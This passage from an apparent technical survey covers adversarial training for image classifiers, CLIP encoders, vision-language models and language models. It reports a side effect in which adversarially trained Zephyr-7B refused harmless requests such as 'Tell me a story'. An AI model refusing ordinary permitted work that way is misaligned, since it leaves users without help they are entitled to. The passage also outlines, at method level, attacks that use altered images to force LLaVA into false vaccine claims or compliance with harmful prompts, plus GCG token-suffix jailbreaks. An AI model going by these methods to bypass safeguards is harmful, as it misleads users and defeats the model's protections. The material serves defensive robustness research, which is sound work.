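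By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid. Some were too ambiguous to recognise, but in 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse can pass for a dog. This seems to happen because the model is fairly robust. Patterns that people don't notice can change a fragile network's answer, but an attacker who wants a robust network to answer "dog" may have to make the picture look like a dog.

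If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is very close to the predicted plateau, but I am wary of reading much into the match.

The three people were all members of the research team, the images are only 32 pixels wide, and the assumption about the other 7,371 images is untested. AutoAttack also optimized every change to fool the network, so the people were never tested on changes designed to fool them.

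The study is still decent evidence that the benchmark understates how robust the best models are. With the invalid images removed, the record model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimated human score rises to 96.5%. But 1,902 of the model's 2,629 errors were on valid images, so invalid images explain only about a quarter of its errors.

### AdvXL: adversarial training on a billion images

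ImageNet pictures are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, so each pass through the network takes more compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) made large-scale training practical with AdvXL, a method that does most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks. It used vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit. The compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the number of patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, while one of 84 by 84 has 6 × 6 = 36, about a seventh as many.

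The largest model went through three rounds of training:

1. It trained on 5.12 billion image samples at 84 pixels, with a two-step PGD attack.
2. It trained on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.
3. It trained on another 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels.

The samples in the first round came from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web, so the model saw each image about four times. Because these images have no class labels, the team trained the image network to match each image to its caption, using a frozen text encoder that others had trained, while the inner attack altered the image to make the match worse.

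Wang, Li and colleagues tested the parts of this recipe on ViT-B, a smaller model, using ImageNet alone. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels for the long first round cut its compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in that round halved the remaining compute and made no difference to robust accuracy. Without the short full-size round, robust accuracy was only 39.3%, and spending that round's compute on a longer first round instead was much less effective.

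They estimate that training on all 5.12 billion samples at full size with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much compute. A simple count of patches and passes gives a factor of eight or nine, which is still a large saving.

The final model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The previous best was 59.6%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%. The model had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it improved against other kinds too:

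| Attack | Budget | Previous best | AdvXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| ℓ1 | 75 | 33.8% | 46.7% |

The ℓ1 figure is still far below the other two, which is one reason to train on several norms at once.

The preprint reports about 15 times the compute of the previous best model. The published version revises the older model's compute upwards, which lowers the ratio to about 12. Both versions list the largest model, ViT-g, at 1.013 billion weights and the next largest, ViT-H, at 304 million. The ViT-H figure is almost certainly a mistake, because a standard ViT-H has about 630 million weights and 304 million is the size of ViT-L, a smaller model.

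### Does robustness level off?

Wang, Li and colleagues report no sign of saturation as they scaled up. These are the main results from the published version, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD:

| Network | Largest training set | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
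| ViT-H | ImageNet | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M, 400 million images | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion images | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K, the same move added 2.2 points. Switching to the larger dataset also raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with no extra compute. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where a larger network helped little without more data.

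The two studies seem to disagree about the returns to scale. At the level of the CIFAR-10 record, the law from Bartoldson and colleagues gives about 2.4 more points for ten times the compute, whereas AdvXL gained 11.4 points for 12 times. But the settings differ in several ways:

- **Budget.** The CIFAR-10 attack can move each value by 8 levels, twice as far as the ImageNet attack.
- **Image size.** A CIFAR-10 picture has so few pixels that a small change can plausibly turn one animal into another. This is probably harder on ImageNet at 4/255, though other researchers have fooled people with small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet pictures.
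- **Data.** The extra CIFAR-10 images came from generators, and their imperfections account for part of the predicted floor. AdvXL used real photographs with much more variety.
- **Starting point.** Earlier ImageNet models had trained on about a million images, so there were easy gains left. Researchers had already used 50 million synthetic images on CIFAR-10.

AdvXL also changed the network, the data and the length of training together, and its eight runs are too few to fit a curve that would show a distant plateau. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so it must have a ceiling on ImageNet. Both studies are probably right about the range they measured, with ImageNet models short of data and CIFAR-10 models having already made most of the easy gains.

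### Scale without adversarial training

Adversarial training would matter less if large models became robust through ordinary training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered colours and brightness, laid geometric patterns over the pictures, manipulated objects, and used existing collections of corrupted photographs and artistic renderings. For each model they measured the attack success rate, the share of images classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

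Ten times as many weights was associated with an attack success rate about 13.4 points lower, and ten times as much training data with one 3.2 points lower. Large models usually train on large datasets, so these figures partly measure the same thing. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of model size was 12.5 points and the effect of data only 0.5. The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images, while models trained on about 155 times as many web images did slightly worse.

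None of these attacks uses the gradients of the model under test, and the changes are often easy to see. The results therefore show that scale helps with unusual pictures, but they are little evidence of how well it protects against an attacker who searches for the worst possible change. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work. Other evidence is discouraging. For example, Nie and colleagues fooled leading commercial models with altered pictures.

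### A geometric explanation

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation for why ordinary training falls short and why adversarial training has not closed the gap. They consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

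$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ values are the variances of the samples along independent directions. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2 dimensions. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have about 10 dimensions by this measure. For an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the set of images it confidently assigns to one class has about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. That set fills almost the whole space of images, so a picture of a dog is always close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. The term "exponential misalignment" refers to how volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would.

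CLIP has the same problem despite its much larger training set. At full image size, the set of pictures that it matches strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" has over 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and the set for a string of random letters has about as many.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer dimensions, though the most robust ones, including the 2024 record model, still had about 250. Most samples look like noise to a person, but for a few classes with unusually low dimensions, the samples from robust networks are recognisable as deer, dogs and horses.

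It is less clear that high dimension causes the weakness. The sampling starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. A high measured dimension could therefore be another symptom of fragility. Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model, in which the distance from a random image to a randomly placed ellipsoid shrinks as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. However, the sets that real networks learn need not be ellipsoids. Lowering the dimension directly and then measuring robust accuracy would be a stronger test.

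## Adversarial training of image encoders and vision-language models

An image encoder such as CLIP outputs an embedding, not a class label, so anyone training it adversarially must first choose what the inner attack should disrupt. That choice determines what data the training needs and which later uses of the encoder the training protects.

### Three targets for the inner attack

In the formulas below, φ is the image encoder being trained and ψ is a fixed text encoder. The unaltered image is x, and z is a copy altered within the budget. Cosine similarity, cos, compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

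The oldest of the three methods is TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It uses one caption tₖ for each of K classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and treats the similarities as a classifier's scores:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

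The attack raises this loss by moving the image's embedding away from the caption for its class y and towards the other captions. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training breaks the link between images and captions. This ruins CLIP's zero-shot classification, in which the encoder classifies images by matching them to captions without training on the task.

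*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of TeCoA. First, TeCoA protects only the captions it trains on, so embeddings may shift badly relative to other captions. Second, it controls only the direction of an embedding, not its length. Doubling the length leaves every cosine similarity the same, but a language model that takes the raw embedding as input may no longer be able to use it.

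Their own method, FARE, uses no captions:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here φ_org is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The attack alters an image to move the new encoder's embedding of it as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would map both the clean and altered images to the original embedding of the clean image, so any system built on CLIP could use it without retraining.

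Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small shift in an embedding can only slightly change its similarity to any caption. If the original and tuned embeddings are a distance d apart and the longer one has length n, the similarity changes by at most 2d/n. With n = 10 and d = 0.5, the change is at most 0.1. They don't prove that d stays small under attack, which would require a certified embedding.

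The third method, ΔCLIP, attacks CLIP's own pretraining task. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained an image encoder from scratch on batches of n captioned pictures with the loss

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between altered picture i and caption j, and τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The first term asks which caption belongs to a picture, and the second asks which picture belongs to a caption.

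Suppose a batch has two pictures, a dog and a bus, and τ is 0.05. If the dog picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the bus caption, the model gives the dog caption a probability of 0.88. An attack that changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.26 lowers the probability to 0.31, which raises the first term for the dog picture from 0.13 to 1.17.

The methods need very different data:

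| Method | Starting point | Pictures | Labels or captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Pretrained CLIP | ImageNet, 1.3 million | A class label for each picture |
| FARE | Pretrained CLIP | Any; ImageNet in the tests | None |
| ΔCLIP | New image encoder, text encoder pretrained on clean data | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | A caption for each picture |

### Fine-tuning an existing encoder

TeCoA and FARE take little compute because they start from a pretrained CLIP model. FARE makes two passes through ImageNet, which is about 2.6 million image samples, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion used to train CLIP. The ten-step attack multiplies the compute per sample by about eight. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate the total at roughly 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

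The original TeCoA used a two-step attack with a budget of only 1/255. Mao and colleagues reported that it improved robustness by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Later comparisons mostly use a ten-step version that Schlarmann and colleagues found to work better, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, using two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The original CLIP averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. After fine-tuning with a budget of 4/255, TeCoA's clean accuracy was 54.2% and FARE's was 61.1%. Under attack with the same budget, they scored 31.9% and 32.4%, so FARE's advantage was almost entirely in clean accuracy. On ImageNet itself, whose labels TeCoA had used in training, TeCoA's accuracy under attack was 11 points higher than FARE's.

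The training budget also matters. FARE kept 67.0% clean accuracy when trained at 2/255, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to 20.5%.

Much of the later work adds richer text to the fine-tuning. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* uses captions of whole scenes to guide the inner attack, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses detailed descriptions for the same purpose. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine FARE's loss with a second one that draws an altered picture towards its own caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch. They argue that FARE does not protect the match between pictures and text, and they report better robustness in classification, captioning and question answering at 2/255.

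*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) falls between TeCoA and ΔCLIP. It starts with a pretrained CLIP but fine-tunes it on captioned web images with CLIP's contrastive loss. TeCoA and FARE are still standard baselines, including in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026).

Robustness to computed perturbations doesn't necessarily help with pictures that are difficult for other reasons. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026) is an audit covering classification, question answering and segmentation (outlining objects in a picture). Robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the audit's natural but difficult scenarios.

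### ΔCLIP and its compute

Like AdvXL, ΔCLIP did most of its training on small pictures with weak attacks. It had three stages:

1. 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels, with a two-step attack and a budget of 4/255.
2. 512 million samples at 224 pixels, with a three-step attack and the same budget.
3. 128 million samples at 336 pixels, with a four-step attack and a budget of 8/255.

Counting patches and passes gives a rough estimate of the compute. The first stage had 89% of the samples but used only a little over half of the compute. Over the whole schedule, the attacks multiplied the image encoder's training compute by about 2.7, compared with 7.7 for a ten-step attack.

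Wang, Xie and colleagues report that training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a group of Google's AI chips. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v4* documentation, 512 is the number of processing cores, and each chip has two, so the pod has 256 chips. Training therefore took about 43,000 chip-hours.

At the chips' peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, that would be 4.3 × 10²² operations, about 30 times the compute of the CIFAR-10 record model. The true figure must be lower, because chips don't run at peak speed for a whole week. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training from scratch impractical for large vision-language models. That is probably true for most university groups, but 43,000 chip-hours is modest for a large AI developer.

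### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP reached 60.0% zero-shot accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and six other datasets. TeCoA and FARE both started from OpenAI's original model, listed as "CLIP", and were trained at 4/255. The 336-pixel version of CLIP scored zero under attack on all seven datasets.

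| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
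| Flowers | 79.2 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

The results under attack come from 1,000 images per dataset, so differences of two or three points mean little, but most of the differences are much larger.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered clean accuracy only a little on ImageNet but a lot on other datasets. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, TeCoA lost 51 points and FARE lost 47. Wang, Xie and colleagues think that both methods overfit to ImageNet because its pictures aren't varied enough. This seems likely, since both methods also improved robustness much less on car models and flowers than on ImageNet.

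ΔCLIP leads except on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where it scored 5.0% under attack and FARE scored 11.1%. None of the three models is usefully robust on EuroSAT, though, because the dataset has ten classes and a model that always predicted the same class would score about 10% under any attack.

ΔCLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT is also 25 points below CLIP's. The gap on ImageNet-A is just as large, but the training data may explain it, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on a different public dataset, scored 46.5% there, about the same as ΔCLIP. OpenCLIP scored 62.3% on EuroSAT, so the training data is a less convincing explanation for that gap. The claim of little or no loss of clean accuracy holds for most datasets but not all.

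### How much of the lead comes from the method

The models in this comparison differ in many ways. ΔCLIP uses ViT-H, which has about twice as many weights as the ViT-L in TeCoA and FARE, and its input images are 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Its training data was more varied, half of its captions came from a model that writes more detailed descriptions than web captions, and its training included an additional captioning loss. Its last training stage also used a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the test budget.

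Some of the clean gains probably don't come from adversarial training. On Stanford Cars, OpenCLIP scored 89.6% with an ordinary ViT-L, almost 12 points more than OpenAI's CLIP and close to ΔCLIP's 91.7%. Isolating the method's effect would require training the same ViT-H on the same data without attacks and then fine-tuning it with FARE. This would also show how much the attacks lower clean accuracy.

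Still, size and resolution are unlikely to explain a rise in robust accuracy from 12.7% to 88.0% on cars, because ordinary CLIP models score zero under attack at either resolution. The variety of attacked images seen during training is a more likely explanation. If so, fine-tuning on a broad set of web images might achieve much of the gain with far less compute.

### Robust encoders inside vision-language models

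CLIP's image encoder is also used in larger systems. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, passes the encoder's embeddings to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. An attacker who can change the embedding can therefore control the answer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six exact sentences, including false claims about vaccines and advice to sell stocks, by altering 25 pictures for each sentence.

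The attack succeeded every time against the original encoder with a budget of 4/255, but never against encoders trained with TeCoA or FARE at 4/255. The attack ran for 10,000 steps. A 500-step version was much less effective, so a short test would have made the original model look safer than it is.

A low attack success rate can also overstate the robustness of a model whose output depends little on the picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the test at 16/255, with ten pictures per sentence, and the attack succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. They suspect that TeCoA makes LLaVA's output depend less on the picture, because LLaVA's captions under the weaker 4/255 attack were worse with TeCoA than with any other robust encoder they tested.

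They also added a second defence, adversarial instruction tuning. Instruction tuning teaches LLaVA to follow requests about pictures by raising the probability of each token in a correct answer. The adversarial version alters the picture to lower those probabilities:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid \phi(x+\delta),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, yₜ is token t of the exchange, and y₍<t₎ is the text before it. The team trained the language model with LoRA and the image encoder at one-twentieth of the usual learning rate. The stronger version, with a five-step attack at 8/255, took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours.

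This training made the model more robust with ΔCLIP, but with an ordinary CLIP encoder it produced what the team calls a "completely crashed model", possibly because an attack on a fragile encoder can put almost any content into the embedding. The language model would then receive no reliable information about the picture, and the encoder would be updated too slowly to fix this. Wang, Xie and colleagues mention the collapse only briefly and give no figures, so it is unclear whether a weaker attack at the start would have prevented it.

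The table shows their results for captioning images from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and for answering questions from VQAv2. CIDEr, which can exceed 100, measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. The question-answering figures are accuracy in percent.

| LLaVA with | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, 4/255 | CIDEr, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
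|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Replacing FARE with ΔCLIP nearly doubled accuracy on attacked questions at 4/255. Tuning at the same budget added another 5.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Tuning at 8/255 is worthwhile mainly against stronger attacks. It added 11.3 points at 8/255, but clean question-answering accuracy fell by 5.3 points and captions got noticeably worse.

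A robust encoder also affects hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are present, the original LLaVA had an F1 score of 85.9 out of 100. The score fell to 75.0 with TeCoA and 77.8 with FARE, but only to 84.8 with ΔCLIP.

### Protecting the text side

A robust image encoder does not protect a vision-language model against harmful text prompts. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts, together with pictures altered to make it comply. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the original model produced harmful output for 24 prompts and the version with FARE for 15. With unaltered pictures, the FARE version still complied with 13 prompts, so the robust encoder removed most of what the attacker gained by altering the pictures.

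CLIP's text encoder is vulnerable too. TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP all keep a text encoder fixed while they train the image encoder on altered pictures, so a misspelt caption can still land in the wrong place. In June 2025, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues published *Robustness in Both Domains*, which applies FARE's idea to text. If ψ_org is the original text encoder, S a sentence and S′ an altered version, the loss is

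$$L_{\text{TextFARE}} = \max_{S':\, d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S') \le k} \left\lVert \psi(S') - \psi_{\text{org}}(S) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The Levenshtein distance, d_Lev, is the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into another. Training used k = 1, a single change.

Because text is discrete, the attack, which they call LEAF, tries out substitutions:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the sentence, put a space in each one in turn, and keep the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
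2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most damaging one.

The number of trials doesn't depend on the length of the sentence, so the program can attack a whole batch at once. Attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of an earlier attack, and gave nearly the same robustness.

LEAF raised accuracy at sorting AG-News items by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when one character was changed. Training on random changes alone gave 9.9 points of this gain, which means much of the weakness was to ordinary typing errors.

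Changing one character can also change a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "cat" into "car". Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, training pushed sentences with different meanings towards the same embedding, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for FARE alone. With the rule, accuracy fell only slightly. Only models with robust image and text encoders withstood attacks on both images and text.

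This helps systems that use CLIP's text encoder, such as image search and image generators. LLaVA doesn't use that encoder because it passes the user's words directly to its language model, which needs its own adversarial training.

### Paying for robustness once

The compute for a robust encoder would be easier to justify if many tasks could share the encoder without further adversarial training. An early test by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, was discouraging. They adversarially pretrained networks on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks.

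Most of the robustness came from adversarial training during fine-tuning. Robust pretraining raised robust accuracy by up to 3.8 points, but its main benefit was faster fine-tuning, which took about 50 epochs instead of 99. In the main experiments, pretraining and fine-tuning both used CIFAR-10 images, so pretraining gave the networks no additional images to learn from.

ΔCLIP's results are more encouraging. It classified 88.0% of attacked car images correctly without training on the car dataset, and LLaVA with ΔCLIP answered 59.6% of questions correctly under attack after ordinary instruction tuning. The difference is probably due to the scale and variety of ΔCLIP's pretraining data and to its captions, which let the encoder take on a new task without fine-tuning that could erase its robustness.

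A smaller-scale alternative is to tune public encoders once and reuse them. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, combine two adversarially tuned encoders with one trained only on clean pictures. Each has its own classifier, and the system gives more weight to the more confident ones. If m is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, its weight is proportional to

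$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

so a classifier with m = 0.9 counts about 3.7 times as much as one with m = 0.6. The idea is that the clean encoder will be most confident on clean pictures and the tuned ones on altered pictures.

The robustness partly transferred to other datasets. Adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on attacked images of house numbers from 13.1% to 59.5%, compared with 87.0% after tuning on house numbers directly. Accuracy on attacked images of traffic signs rose from 17.2% to 55.0%, compared with 74.9% after tuning on traffic signs.

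These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacker in this test knew the public encoder's training method and data but didn't attack the combined system directly. In one experiment, on pictures of animals, combining three encoders without adversarial tuning raised robust accuracy from 35.5% to 59.4%, and tuning raised it to 74.7%. More than half of the gain therefore came from using encoders that the attack had not targeted. The system also has to run three encoders for every picture.

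*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that robustness can transfer fully in a simplified setting. The model is a linear transformer, a stripped-down version of the network behind language models. It learns each task in context, from labelled examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. Each task has two classes of points. All tasks share the same feature means μ and variances λ and differ only by a random rotation of the space. The attacker can shift the query by a limited ℓ2 distance but cannot change the labelled examples.

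The best robust classifier for such a task gives feature i a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where τ is zero without attacks and grows with the budget. Take a weak but steady feature with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and a strong but noisy one with mean 1 and variance 1. Without attacks, the best weights are 10 and 1. A typical example then scores 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 2, but a shift of length 0.51 can change the score by 5.1, more than enough to reverse the answer. For attacks of that length, τ is 1 and the best weights are about 0.1 and 0.5. A typical example scores about 0.51, and the same shift changes this by only 0.26.

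Because the tasks share their means and variances, they also share τ. The transformer can store it during adversarial pretraining and use the clean examples just to work out the rotation. After pretraining on T tasks with N examples each, the robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

with high probability. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited data, except in the simplest case, where all the informative features have the same variance.

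The theorem has several conditions:

- The attacker's shift must be shorter than the distance from the origin to the centre of a class.
- The transformer needs at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the informative features.
- Training has to find the lowest possible loss. Kumano proves that gradual training gets there only for a restricted two-layer model.

The theorem doesn't cover a new task with different variances, which would need a different τ. Robust prediction also requires more labelled data from the user. To get equally close to the lowest possible error, ordinary prediction needs one labelled example, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of features.

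Kumano also tested small transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image classification, using classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

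## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training of an image classifier relies on a gradient-based attack and a loss that defines a wrong answer, and both need rethinking for a language model.

The attack is harder because text consists of separate tokens. A language model maps each token in the prompt to an embedding, and a program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. But a small step along the gradient almost always leads to a vector that belongs to no token, so an attacker who can only type has to pick whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten tokens to a prompt, and the attacker can't move from one to another in small gradient steps.

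The loss is harder to define because a model can refuse or comply with a dangerous request in many ways. *MIXAT* (2025) notes that lowering the probability of one harmful reply is therefore not enough.

### The three-part loss

The usual solution is a loss with three terms, which *HarmBench* (2024) introduced alongside a large set of standard tests for attacks on language models. Each training example has a harmful request, a safe reply and a harmful reply. The loss also uses ordinary requests u with good answers v. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the loss for one example as

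$$L = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\ \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

Here x̂ is the harmful request after the inner attack has altered it. The "toward" term raises the probability of the safe reply, the "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful one, and the utility term preserves general ability. The inner attack searches for the change that makes a particular harmful reply most likely, whereas the usual attack on image models only has to make the correct label less likely.

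Suppose that under attack a model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.5, and that it gives the ordinary answer 0.4. The three loss terms are then 1.61, −0.69 and 0.92. If training changes the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.01, the terms become 0.22, −4.61 and 0.92. The away term has no minimum, so the model can keep lowering its loss by making an already unlikely harmful reply less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to limit this.

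The original version in *HarmBench* uses −log(1 − p) for the away term, where p is the probability of the harmful reply. This term falls from 0.69 to 0.01 in the same example and then levels off. Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust and useful when they tried it with their own method, although it seems like a neater solution.

Without the utility term, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also propose an alternative called CAPO, which needs no ordinary requests. It measures how far training has moved the model from its original version p₀:

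$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid\hat{x})}{p_0(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid\hat{x})}{p_0(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}$$

The loss is the squared difference between h and a target, 1/(2β). With β = 0.25, the target is 2, so the ratio of safe to harmful probability under attack should be e², or about 7.4, times the original model's ratio without an attack. Raising h past the target doesn't reduce the loss.

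Even with a utility term, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests. After adversarial training with the method from *HarmBench*, the open chat model Zephyr-7B refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The same change of tone got it to answer a dangerous request. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which harmful requests are mostly commands. Common ability tests can miss the problem because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation.

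### Searching over words

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), the training method in *HarmBench*, trains a model against attacks made of real text. It generates them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to the request. GCG uses the gradient as a rough guide to which token swaps might help, tries many of them and keeps the best. GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights.

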